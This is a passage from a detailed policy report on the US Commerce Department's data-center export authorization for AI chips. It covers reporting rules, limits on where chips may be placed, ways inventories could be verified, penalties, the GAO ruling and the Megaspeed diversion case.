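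BIS never enforced the rule, having announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not, two days before the 15 May compliance deadline. The first count would have been due on 1 August. The clause is still worth reading closely because it shows what BIS thought it needed to know about chips abroad.

### Universal and national authorizations

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send controlled AI chips to any country, including allies such as Germany. BIS softened this with license exceptions and split the Data Center VEU into universal and national types.

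The universal type was for companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies and partners, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. One approval let such a company install chips in many countries. The national type covered one country at a time, so an Emirati company that wanted data centers at home and in Saudi Arabia would have needed a national authorization for each. Companies based in Macau or a D:5 country could get neither type.

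A company from outside the close-ally countries could get a national authorization only if "their government" had an arrangement with the United States. The October 2024 preamble had been inconsistent about whether the arrangement had to be with the host government or the applicant's own, and this wording suggests the applicant's own. If either party ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the national authorizations that depended on it and stop universal holders from operating in that country.

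BIS edited the application list, Supplement No. 8, at the same time. In June 2026, the list still had one set of questions for both General and Data Center applicants. But Supplement No. 10 required applicants to follow the US rules on investment in Chinese technology as if they were American, and to send BIS any notifications those rules called for. They also had to report shares or debt held by anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country, except stakes under 1% or $1 million (whichever was lower) in companies listed on a close-ally stock exchange.

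Supplement No. 10 had more realistic supply-chain rules than the 2024 text, which banned all Chinese equipment. An applicant had to show that it did not depend on advanced AI chips or certain advanced networking equipment from companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. It also could not use equipment or services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks.

### What operators had to count

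Paragraph 10 called for "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" twice a year. It differed from the 2024 inventory in almost every respect:

| | October 2024 inventory | 2025 chip-accounting clause |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |
| Unit | "Eligible items", which could be cards or servers | Chips |
| Chips covered | Possibly only those received under the authorization | All at or above the 3A090.a performance level |
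| Companies covered | The approved operator | The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries |
| Breakdown by site | No | Yes |
| Chip type | Not expressly | Yes |
| Losses | No | Yes |
| Uses and customers | In the same report | Not in the clause |

Counting chips removes the confusion between cards and servers, since a server with eight H100s counts as eight. The count also no longer depends on the legal route used to obtain the chips, so an operator with 5,000 chips obtained under an individual license and 5,000 under the authorization would report 10,000.

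The extension to parents and subsidiaries is perhaps the biggest change. An operator approved in the Emirates would have had to count the chips in its Saudi data centers too. The wording is less clear about sister companies. If a Gulf holding company owns both the approved operator and a second data-center business, the second business is a subsidiary of the parent but not of the operator.

#### Chips bought, approved, transferred and installed

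BIS wanted separate counts of the chips that the company had purchased, been approved to export to facilities in given countries, reexported, transferred and installed. It also wanted to know who received the transferred chips. An operator with 6,000 chips running and 1,900 in storage could have reported them in its 2024 inventory as a single total of 7,900. Under paragraph 10, it would have reported the 6,000 installed chips separately.

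BIS did not define "installed", so the operator would have had to decide whether to count a server that was in its rack but had no power yet. BIS also did not say what period the purchase figures should cover. One company might have reported what it bought in the past six months and another everything it had ever bought, and adding those figures would not have given a meaningful total.

"Types" is vague as well, since an operator could write "H100" without saying which version it had.

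Read literally, the clause required a company to report only the chips installed in close-ally countries. BIS asked for counts in all destinations "except Macau, destinations specified in Country Group D:5, and countries not listed" among the close allies. Under that wording, a company had to give counts for Germany and Japan but not for the United Arab Emirates, where BIS had more reason to want them.

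This looks like a drafting mistake. The paragraph opens by requiring a "complete" count for each facility, and the list that follows only gives examples of what the count includes, so BIS could still have insisted on the Emirati figures. But an operator that wanted to disclose as little as possible could have argued that the clause didn't require them.

#### Total compute and losses

The second half of paragraph 10 required a breakdown of the company's total computing power everywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. It expressly included chips that the company had transferred but not yet installed. BIS did not specify a unit, but it used TPP for the limits in paragraph 6, so TPP is the obvious choice.

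Reporting both chips and computing power provides a simple check, because the total should match the models and quantities that the company lists.

The company also had to account for losses from causes "such as loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". From the 2024 reports, an analyst could calculate that, say, 100 chips had left, but not tell why. Under paragraph 10, the company would have had to explain, perhaps by reporting that 60 had failed and it had sold 40. A chip that moves from Abu Dhabi to Dubai is a loss for the first building but not for the company, so subtracting relocated chips from the company's total would give too low a figure.

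BIS still did not ask for serial numbers, so an operator could hide a swap of identical chips by reporting no losses and no arrivals.

### Limits on where companies could put their chips

The count was also necessary for enforcing paragraph 6, which limited how much of its computing power a universal holder could place in certain countries. If T is the total TPP of the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own, the limits were:

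- TPP outside the close-ally countries: at most 25% of T
- TPP in any one country outside them: at most 7% of T
- TPP outside the United States, for US companies only: at most 50% of T

A US company that owned 400,000 H100 SXM modules could have put up to 200,000 of them abroad, including up to 100,000 outside the close-ally countries, with no more than 28,000 in any one country outside that group. To place the full 100,000 (25%), it would have needed at least four such countries, since three at 7% each come to only 21%.

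BIS could not have enforced these limits with shipping records alone, because the shares depend on chips that never cross a border. If the company had 28,000 modules in the Emirates and then scrapped 100,000 old ones in Texas, its Emirati share would rise from 7% to 9.3%. Paragraph 6 barred the company from transferring or installing more than its share, so it probably would not have had to remove any chips, but it could not have added more in the Emirates. BIS would need to know about the scrapped chips in Texas to tell that this restriction applied.

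An export control agency would therefore have collected data on computing power inside the United States, because a company would have had to count its chips to show that half of them were in the country.

The limits had two weaknesses. First, they covered only chips that the company owned, and many companies rent theirs. A cloud provider that leased 50,000 modules from a finance company could leave them out of its shares, even though they were running in its building. Second, BIS measured the 50% limit only on the reporting dates, so a US company could go over it in March and be back under it by 1 August. BIS set no measurement dates for the 25% and 7% limits, so they presumably applied to every transfer.

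National holders had no such percentages. But Supplement No. 10 mentions "relevant caps" and "chip allocations", and BIS would have needed a reliable count to enforce those too.

### Notice of moves and security standards

A universal holder had to tell BIS 60 days before moving any chips between countries under its authorization. It also had to give notice of planned data centers in countries it had not mentioned before. BIS could respond by requiring a license for the move or setting extra conditions.

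The notice would have told BIS about a move before it happened, whereas a chip count could arrive six months after. But BIS did not say whether the notice had to include the number of chips, their type or the destination building. The duty did not apply to moves within a country or to national holders.

Security standards fill most of the rest of the supplement. Companies could have no ownership or influence connected to Macau or a D:5 country, and had to vet anyone who could enter a data center without an escort. Server areas could have no windows. Each site needed a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. BIS also adopted parts of a Pentagon building standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

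Data centers had to meet computer security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's program for approving cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The assessor would not necessarily count chips, but the FedRAMP controls include keeping an inventory of system components. An operator that passed should therefore have had a decent equipment list to use in preparing its report.

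But BIS delayed the main security paragraphs, including the one on outside assessors, until 15 January 2026. Even if BIS had enforced the rule on schedule, operators could have filed their first count in August 2025 without any outside assessment.

Some of the less dramatic requirements would have done more for the data:

- Operators had to inspect and inventory chips on arrival.
- They had to report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days.
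- They needed disposal procedures that someone could verify.
- They had to keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits.

With arrival inventories, for example, an auditor could trace the total in an August report back to individual deliveries.

### The two-site example under the 2025 clause

Suppose nothing changes for the invented operator in the United Arab Emirates between November, when it moved 1,000 cards from Abu Dhabi to Dubai, and its February report. A full count under paragraph 10 would contain figures like these:

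| | Abu Dhabi | Dubai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 plug-in cards | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| H100 SXM modules | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All chips | 7,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Approximate TPP | 85 million | 75 million | 160 million |

With these figures, BIS would not mistake servers for chips or miss the move to Dubai. It would also see that Abu Dhabi has 58% of the chips but only 53% of the computing power, because all of its chips are the slower type.

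The relocation entry would explain why Abu Dhabi's count fell from 8,000 in August to 7,000 in February. It might also show a temporary move. If the 1,000 cards had gone back to Abu Dhabi in December, the site totals for August and February would match even though the operator had relocated the cards twice.

BIS would also have learned of the first delivery much sooner. The cards arrived on 1 July, so they would appear in the report due on 1 August. Under the October 2024 text, the operator could have waited until 15 January. The first report on the Dubai servers would be due slightly later, on 1 February instead of 15 January. For chips that arrive at a steady rate, the average reporting delay falls from about 106 days to 91, assuming the operator counts its chips on the day it reports. BIS did not specify a counting date, but it measured the 50% limit on the reporting dates.

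All this depends on the operator giving a complete count. The United Arab Emirates is not one of the close allies, so an operator that relied on the double negative might omit both installed counts and report only the company-wide total of 160 million TPP. That total could represent about 13,200 cards, 10,100 modules or any mixture of the two, in either city.

As an Emirati company, the operator would have needed a national authorization, so the percentage limits would not have applied. If it had been a US company with a universal authorization, it would have needed at least 2.3 billion TPP worldwide (about 145,000 H100 SXM modules) to keep its Emirati share within 7%.

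### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding it and issue a replacement "in the future", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the meantime, BIS would tell its officials not to enforce the rule.

The announcement did not change the Code of Federal Regulations, which still contained BIS's Supplement No. 10, including paragraph 10, on 26 August 2026. BIS had replaced the 2024 program with a version that it would not enforce, and it had not formally restored the old one. A company with an approved data center might reasonably have concluded that it owed no chip count, while a more cautious one might have kept following the 2024 terms. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

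BIS's website could also mislead even a careful reader who relies on its labels without checking dates. Alongside the 2025 text of Supplement No. 10, it has carried a November 2024 copy of section 748.15 labeled "This version is the current regulation". That copy lists only the General and Data Center types, with no universal or national split.

#### The GAO decision

In November 2025, according to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect, so that Congress can reject it.

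Commerce argued that the press release only began the process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and told the public how officials would use their discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, GAO agreed that the rescission was not final, since Commerce had not taken the steps needed to complete it. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone the rule covered. The non-enforcement policy was therefore itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

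GAO compared the case to one about credit unions. Their regulator had announced in a press statement that some of them no longer had to report income from overdraft fees, and GAO had found that the statement was also a rule. The comparison fits paragraph 10 well, because GAO counted reporting requirements among those Commerce had suspended.

GAO's decision confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce finished rescinding it. This changed little for data centers in practice, because GAO was deciding whether Commerce had to notify Congress and did not order BIS to start collecting chip counts.

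#### What the November 2026 rule changed

On 19 November 2026, BIS published the rule that rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. In its summary, BIS wrote that the new rule "formally rescinds the regulations implementing" the old one. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes the change in similar terms. But Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had removed "most" of the old rule and identified two parts that BIS kept: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

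Neither of these concerns data centers, which suggests that Supplement No. 10 is gone. The supplement's own text also suggests this. Several of its paragraphs restrict the training and storage of AI models under classification 4E091, which Morrison Foerster reported that BIS had removed. If BIS had kept the supplement unchanged, those paragraphs would refer to a category that no longer exists.

This is still an inference, because BIS's summary does not mention the Data Center VEU. BIS listed Part 748 among the parts of its regulations that it amended, but it could have amended that part without changing section 748.15. Part 748 covers much more than this program. For example, it contains the procedure for getting onto BIS's list of approved chip designers, and the new rule changes how BIS treats chips from designers that are not approved.

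Even if BIS deleted Supplement No. 10, the 2024 wording would not return automatically. The detailed instructions at the end of a Federal Register rule determine what the Code says, and BIS had several options:

- It could have restored the 2024 versions of section 748.15 and Supplement No. 8.
- It could have removed the universal and national types but kept some of the 2025 edits.
- It could have ended the data-center program altogether.

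Supplement No. 7, the public list, also serves the older General VEU, so removing the 2025 changes would not by itself empty it.

Supplement No. 10 is probably gone and the other texts are probably close to their 2024 wording, but BIS's summary and the law firms' descriptions are not enough to confirm this. Describing the 2024 reports or the 2025 chip count as a current duty would require checking the amendments themselves.

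An approved operator's next report depends on which terms are in force. If BIS restored the 2024 terms, the report is due on 15 January 2027 and may contain only a general inventory. If paragraph 10 is somehow still in force, the operator has until 1 February but must count the chips in each building. The operator should also check its approval letter, since BIS could have set reporting conditions there that do not appear in the Code.

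## How the reports can be checked

The operator reports its own inventory, and the October 2024 text did not require an outside auditor or the host government to confirm it. An operator that had secretly sold 320 chips could therefore keep counting them in its total. To detect this, BIS would have to compare the inventory with suppliers' figures, read the operator's records or inspect the chips in person.

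### Comparing the inventory with suppliers' figures

The comparison works like a shop's stock check:

opening stock + receipts − losses − authorized removals = expected stock

The expected stock should match a physical count of the chips. Authorized removals are chips that left with BIS's permission or moved to another approved site of the same company. For a single site, chips that arrive from another site count as receipts.

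Suppose the invented operator in the United Arab Emirates starts the new year with 7,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and 5,000 in Dubai. By the end of June, 250 more H100 servers (2,000 chips) have reached Dubai. The operator has scrapped 50 failed plug-in cards in Abu Dhabi and, with BIS's permission, permanently returned ten servers (80 chips) from Dubai to Taiwan. Then 40 more servers disappear from Dubai.

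| | Abu Dhabi | Dubai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 7,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Receipts | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Losses | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Authorized removals | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected stock | 6,950 | 6,920 | 13,870 |
| Counted stock | 6,950 | 6,600 | 13,550 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 320 | 320 |

BIS has independent figures for only part of the calculation. It can get the number of chips received from export filings and reexporters' reports, and it should have a record of any reexports it permitted. The opening stock, the losses and the final count all come from the operator.

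Whether BIS notices the shortfall therefore depends on what the operator tells it:

- If the operator truthfully reports 13,550 chips, BIS can see the gap.
- If it claims that only 210 servers arrived, its own figures balance, but the server maker's report of 250 contradicts them.
- If it claims to have scrapped 370 chips instead of 50, the figures balance and no supplier's report contradicts them.
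- If it reports 13,870 chips, everything matches and BIS sees nothing wrong.

The 2025 chip-accounting clause would have made the operator explain its losses, but it could have lied about those too.

An error in the first inventory is also hard to detect. An operator that leaves out 500 older chips could sell them later, and its reports would not show a shortfall. To detect the omission, BIS would need an independent count at the start, or at least the supplier records for chips that arrived before the authorization.

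The comparison works better for each site than for the whole company. An unrecorded move, like that of the 1,000 cards in November, would leave the company total unchanged but show up as a shortfall at one site and an equal surplus at the other.

### Reading the operator's records

The October 2024 regulation in the Federal Register provided for reviews of program records "on a periodic basis" but set no interval. Operators and suppliers also had to let BIS review their records on request, including at their premises.

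A records review could expose the false claim about scrapped chips. A company that scraps 320 chips would normally have a recycler's invoice, an insurance claim or a warranty exchange. If it claims that the chips are still running, it should have maintenance tickets and customer bills for the servers that contain them. Making all these documents consistent with a false report is much harder than changing one number in a spreadsheet.

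Records are also the best way to check how customers used the chips. Billing data and system logs can show who rented 3,000 chips in July, which an inspector looking at the racks in December cannot see.

The gaps can still be too small to notice. At full load, 40 H100 servers draw about 400 kilowatts, or about 5% of what all the H100 servers in Dubai should draw. The operator could explain the difference by saying some machines were idle. BIS also did not list the documents an operator had to keep for this purpose. It asked applicants to describe their record-keeping system, so the quality of the evidence would vary between operators.

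### Visiting the sites

Among these checks, only an on-site visit can let BIS count the chips itself. A visit could reveal that the operator that reported 13,870 chips had 13,550.

But an inspector sees only what is on site that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection. With enough warning, an operator with sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, about 120 kilometers apart, could also move servers between them and show the same ones twice. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or recording serial numbers.

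Inspectors would also need to look inside some of the servers, because an empty server looks much like a full one from the outside. Nvidia's management software can list the serial numbers of the chips in a server, which is faster than opening it, but inspectors would be trusting a computer that the operator controls.

#### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to check all 13,870 chips. She can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share *d* of the chips is missing and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds every one is about (1 − *d*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, she needs:

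*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*)

| Share missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(These figures are slightly too high for a real inventory, because the inspector would not check the same chip twice.)

In the example, 2.3% of the operator's chips are missing, so she would need to check about 129 chips. If she sampled only in Dubai, where 4.6% of the chips are missing, 64 would be enough. She would find nothing wrong by sampling only in Abu Dhabi, however many chips she checked, because all the missing chips are from the Dubai stock.

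An inspector has to check about 299 chips to detect a 1% loss, whether the data center has 12,000 chips or 200,000. But a 1% loss at the larger site is 2,000 chips. To detect a loss of 320 chips there, she would have to check almost 1,900.

If whole servers are missing, checking all eight chips in each of 38 randomly chosen servers is much less likely to reveal the loss than checking 304 chips chosen individually. The inspector saves time but makes only 38 random choices, so her chance of detecting a 1% loss falls from 95% to about 32%.

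The list of serial numbers also has to come from someone other than the operator, because the operator could leave the missing chips off its own list. The suppliers are the obvious source, but BIS would have to ask them for the numbers separately, since the regular reports did not require serial numbers.

Even with a good list, a missing chip is only a reason to investigate, since it might be at a repair shop. If the inspector checks a sample of 129 chips and finds one missing, the total number missing could be anywhere from a few to several hundred.

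### Checking the country by ping time

In January 2025, BIS began asking applicants for the national type of authorization to describe their ability to verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. The question was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the November 2026 rule has probably removed it along with the national type.

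A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another, which answers immediately. The ping time is how long the round trip takes. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × ping time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a trusted server in Abu Dhabi within 2 milliseconds over fiber, it is at most 200 kilometers away. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. A slow answer proves little, since heavy traffic could explain it. A fast answer is strong evidence, because the operator cannot make a signal travel faster than light. (Radio signals are faster than light in fiber, so a limit that holds for any connection would be 150 kilometers per millisecond.)

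This is precise enough to rule out China, because the nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,300 kilometers from Abu Dhabi and an answer from there would take at least 15 milliseconds even by radio. It cannot always show that a chip is in the Emirates, because the Omani town of Buraimi is only about 145 kilometers from Abu Dhabi. Using several trusted servers in different cities would narrow the area.

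Ping times are of little use for telling buildings apart. The ping times of two server halls a kilometer apart differ by about a hundredth of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in network delays would hide. A move from Abu Dhabi to Dubai would add at least 1.2 milliseconds over fiber. An analyst might notice that, but a change in the network route could have the same effect.

A more serious problem is that the trusted server may not be able to tell which machine answered. An operator could ship its chips to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Abu Dhabi to answer for them. To prevent this, each chip would need a secret key that nobody could copy, and would have to sign a new random number from the server with that key each time. BIS did not ask for anything like this. It also did not say how precise the method had to be or how often operators should use it, and it did not require them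 to send in the results.

### Penalties and loss of status

BIS could suspend or revoke an operator's authorization, and the export rules prohibit false statements to the agency. These rules give an operator a reason to report honestly if it thinks BIS might detect a false report, but BIS cannot use them to find missing chips.

The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* gives the maximum fine as twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation. At $280,000 each, the 40 missing servers are worth $11.2 million, so the maximum would be about $22.4 million. If the operator thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most $2.2 million, far less than the servers are worth. An administration official quoted in the article said the current penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors".

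A growing operator might worry more about losing the authorization than about a fine, because the authorization is its easiest way to get new chips. The loss would matter much less to an operator that already had all the chips it wanted.

Revocation could also leave BIS with less information about the operators it trusted least. Only operators that "make use of" the authorization had to file reports, so an operator that had lost it could argue that it no longer had to file them. BIS would then stop receiving that operator's inventories.

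The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revoked validated end-user status before. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists a September 2025 rule that revoked authorizations in China, and describes the change as closing a "loophole" for Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories. The rule is evidence that BIS will withdraw the status when its policy changes, but not much evidence of how it would treat a false inventory.

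### GAO's review of the China program

The best public evidence on how BIS checks validated end users comes from the older program. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) examined that program in China about a year after it began, when Commerce had approved five companies there.

Commerce planned to review each company every six months using public data, the company's own reports and intelligence. Once a company started receiving goods under the program, Commerce would also use export filings and suppliers' data. The interagency committee could then decide to send someone to the site.

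The approved companies had agreed to the site visits, but the Chinese government had not. In October 2007, China's commerce ministry barred Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

Commerce tried to visit validated end users under a 2004 agreement that covered companies receiving goods under individual licenses. The agreement required a statement from the Chinese ministry about each shipment, which the validated end-user rules did not. This paperwork defeated part of the program's purpose, and one company told GAO that some of its suppliers had kept using licenses to avoid it. Commerce asked to make one visit under the agreement, but the two governments postponed it.

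Commerce also had no final procedures for choosing which companies to visit or how to conduct the visits. Its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the visits. Commerce replied that it already had general procedures for inspections and would tailor each visit to the company. GAO disagreed because those procedures were for checking goods under a particular license, and a review of a validated end user was supposed to be more comprehensive.

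GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the China program until it had fixed both problems. Commerce disagreed, but reached a new agreement with China in January 2009 and told GAO that it had begun the visits. GAO then marked its recommendations as implemented. The agreement is classified, so the public cannot tell what it allows inspectors to do.

The same problem could arise with data centers. An operator in Saudi Arabia can agree to a visit, but US officials still need the Saudi government's permission to carry it out. The assurances that BIS wanted from governments could have secured that permission in advance, if they covered inspections.

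### How many inspectors BIS has

BIS has few people abroad to do this work. In June 2025, it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that by July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and had requested money for 65. He said enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

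The Bureau of Industry and Security says it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers conducted more than 1,400 checks in fiscal year 2024, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki.

These checks cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and BIS did not say how many involved AI chips. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. If there were 12 officers all year, each did about 135, or more than one every two working days. An officer at that pace can confirm that a machine is where it should be, but has little time to look for 299 serial numbers in a server hall. Under the guidelines GAO described in 2008, an officer could inspect the records instead of the goods.

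BIS could probably manage the program at the size it expected. If all ten applicants in its paperwork estimate were approved and had two sites each, visiting every site twice a year would mean 40 visits, equal to about 2% of the checks in 2025, though each visit would take longer than an ordinary check.

It is harder to say how many inspectors BIS would need for a larger program. In a 2025 review, GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

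### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is the most prominent recent case of possible diversion through data centers in Southeast Asia. The case does not test the Data Center VEU reports, because data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia generally did not need the authorization before November 2026. BIS added the three countries to its country-based license requirement that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The case is still a good example of how counts by different people can disagree.

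Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and confirmed that all the chips were there, according to Thairath Online. The article also says Bloomberg found that the number of imported chips did not match the data centers, but found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, a Ben's Bites summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the gap at tens of thousands of chips.

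Both could be right, because Nvidia may have found every chip that was supposed to be in the buildings it visited while other chips never reached those buildings. In the stock formula, a perfect count does not help if the receipts omit some imports.

The official timeline comes from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments do not say how many chips the agents found, or whether they counted any.

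Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks but no AI chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The racks looked as if nobody had ever unpacked them. The official who described the search said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

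This evidence is weaker than it first appears. It comes from one unnamed official, and it is unclear from the article whether police searched the data-center space the subsidiary rents or its Jakarta office 45 kilometers away, where thousands of chips would not be expected anyway.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported in November that Malaysia's trade ministry was also working with customs to find out whether chips that SpeedMatrix imported had left the country.

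US prosecutors made their most specific allegation on 8 December 2026, when they charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). They allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed, helped coordinate the shipments to China and used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The Justice Department describes him as a fugitive, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

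Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its records list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware but do not show that any of it reached China, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). Some of the contracted hardware may not have been delivered, so we can't determine from this figure how many chips the company received.

The public evidence so far shows a serious mismatch between imports and known data centers, but not how many chips are missing or where they are. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The auditor should start with the suppliers' serial numbers and try to find each chip, because starting with the company's own list of data centers could repeat the problem with Nvidia's inspections.

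## How many facilities are covered

As far as the public record shows, the program has never covered a data center. None appears on any dated copy of Supplement No. 7, the official list of validated end users. In early December 2026, 26 months after BIS created the program, there was no public sign of an approval or an application.

### What the list shows

| Date | General entries | Data Center entries |
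|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 February 2025 | 8 | 0 |
| 27 August 2025 | 8 | 0 |
| 31 December 2025 | 5, if BIS made no other changes | 0, on the same assumption |

All the known changes were removals from the older program. In December 2024, BIS (2024) removed three companies, including Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing tools. At the end of 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's factory in Xi'an, SK hynix's in Wuxi and Intel Semiconductor's in Dalian. That should leave AMD, Applied Materials, Lam Research and a Boeing composites plant in China, plus GE in India.

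The last row is calculated from the August list and the removal rule. BIS publishes additions in the Federal Register, so a data center added to the list would be easy to notice.

An entry can cover many facilities. Lam Research's single entry on BIS's August 2025 list covers 23 locations in China, mostly warehouses and service offices. An entry for a large cloud provider could similarly have covered all its data centers in a country.

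The list does not include applications that are pending, withdrawn or refused, so it cannot show how many BIS has received.

The list may also be missing some approved companies. When BIS removed the three factories, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Limits on Exports of Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology to China* mentioned press reports that a fourth company would lose its status too. That company appears to have been TSMC, a Taiwanese chip maker with a factory in Nanjing. BIS's annual report also said the change affected Taiwanese-owned factories, but neither the February nor the August 2025 list includes one. If TSMC held the status without being listed, that would fit Nixon Peabody's account that a letter from BIS was enough.

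A data center could therefore have a letter that the public doesn't know about. But an operator seems unlikely to keep quiet about it for long, since companies tend to announce permission to buy thousands of AI chips.

### The ten applications BIS expected

BIS's forecast of ten applications comes from the paperwork estimate in the Federal Register notice. BIS did not say whether it meant ten a year or ten in total. Such estimates are normally annual, in which case BIS would have expected about 20 by now.

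The same estimate allows 29.4 minutes for each of the ten submissions, which is too little time to write a cybersecurity plan, a technology control plan and a description of the security at every site. The figure makes more sense as an average for the whole online system that BIS uses for license applications and product classifications. BIS put the total for that system at 33,133 hours, or about 67,600 submissions at that average, most of them presumably much simpler. BIS seems to have added the ten submissions to an existing estimate without working out how long they would take. It gave no separate figure for the twice-yearly reports.

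The 29.4-minute figure is almost useless for understanding the program, but the ten applications suggest that BIS was planning for a few large operators it could vet one by one. A general census of data centers abroad would need far more than ten applications.

A small number of validated end users can account for a lot of trade. When BIS removed the three chip factories, it expected their suppliers to file an extra 1,000 license applications a year, or about 330 per factory. At that rate, ten approvals could in principle have replaced thousands of licenses.

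An AI data center probably needs fewer licenses than a chip factory. A chip factory buys machines, spare parts, chemicals and software from many suppliers, and many of those purchases can need a license. A data center buys large numbers of a few products, and one license can cover tens of thousands of chips. The authorization saves its holder from applying repeatedly, so it is less useful to a company that only has to apply once or twice.

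### Why the program has seen so little use

BIS has not explained the empty list, and no operator seems to have said publicly why it did not take part. The possible explanations therefore rest mostly on timing and on what operators did instead.

#### The rules kept changing

BIS's January 2025 rewrite took effect 103 days after the data-center program began. BIS created the older validated end-user program on 19 June 2007, and the earliest Federal Register notices cited on the current list are from four months later, on 19 October 2007. At that pace, BIS would have rewritten the data-center program before approving the first data center.

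The rewrite can explain why the list was empty in early 2025, but not why it was still empty long afterward. The non-enforcement period might explain that. For 18 months, from May 2025 to November 2026, the regulations contained terms that BIS had said it would not enforce. An operator could have spent a year preparing for a FedRAMP High assessment and then seen BIS drop the requirement, or followed the simpler 2024 terms and found that the committee wanted more.

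The committee was still making decisions during this time, including the 2025 decision to remove the three Chinese factories. BIS was also approving large exports of AI chips to the Gulf. The uncertainty may have discouraged operators from seeking this authorization, but it did not stop them from getting chips.

#### The security terms

The terms were demanding. The 2024 version called for a plan to keep out all Chinese equipment, and the 2025 version would have added windowless server areas and annual outside assessments. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists the program among the Biden administration's constraints on the spread of AI abroad, although BIS had presented it as a way to speed up exports.

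But strict security did not deter G42, the largest AI company in the United Arab Emirates and the most obvious candidate. G42 announced that it would run its licensed chips under a compliance framework called the Regulated Technology Environment, which its press release describes as approved under BIS guidelines. If G42 was willing to accept tight controls under a license, it might have accepted them under the Data Center VEU too, though a negotiated framework can leave out a requirement that a company cannot meet, such as a ban on every Chinese-made part.

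CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials accepted the national security case for export controls but were frustrated with how the United States applied them and classified their country. Their complaint was about export controls in general, so it is weak evidence about the data-center validated end-user program.

#### Licenses and government deals

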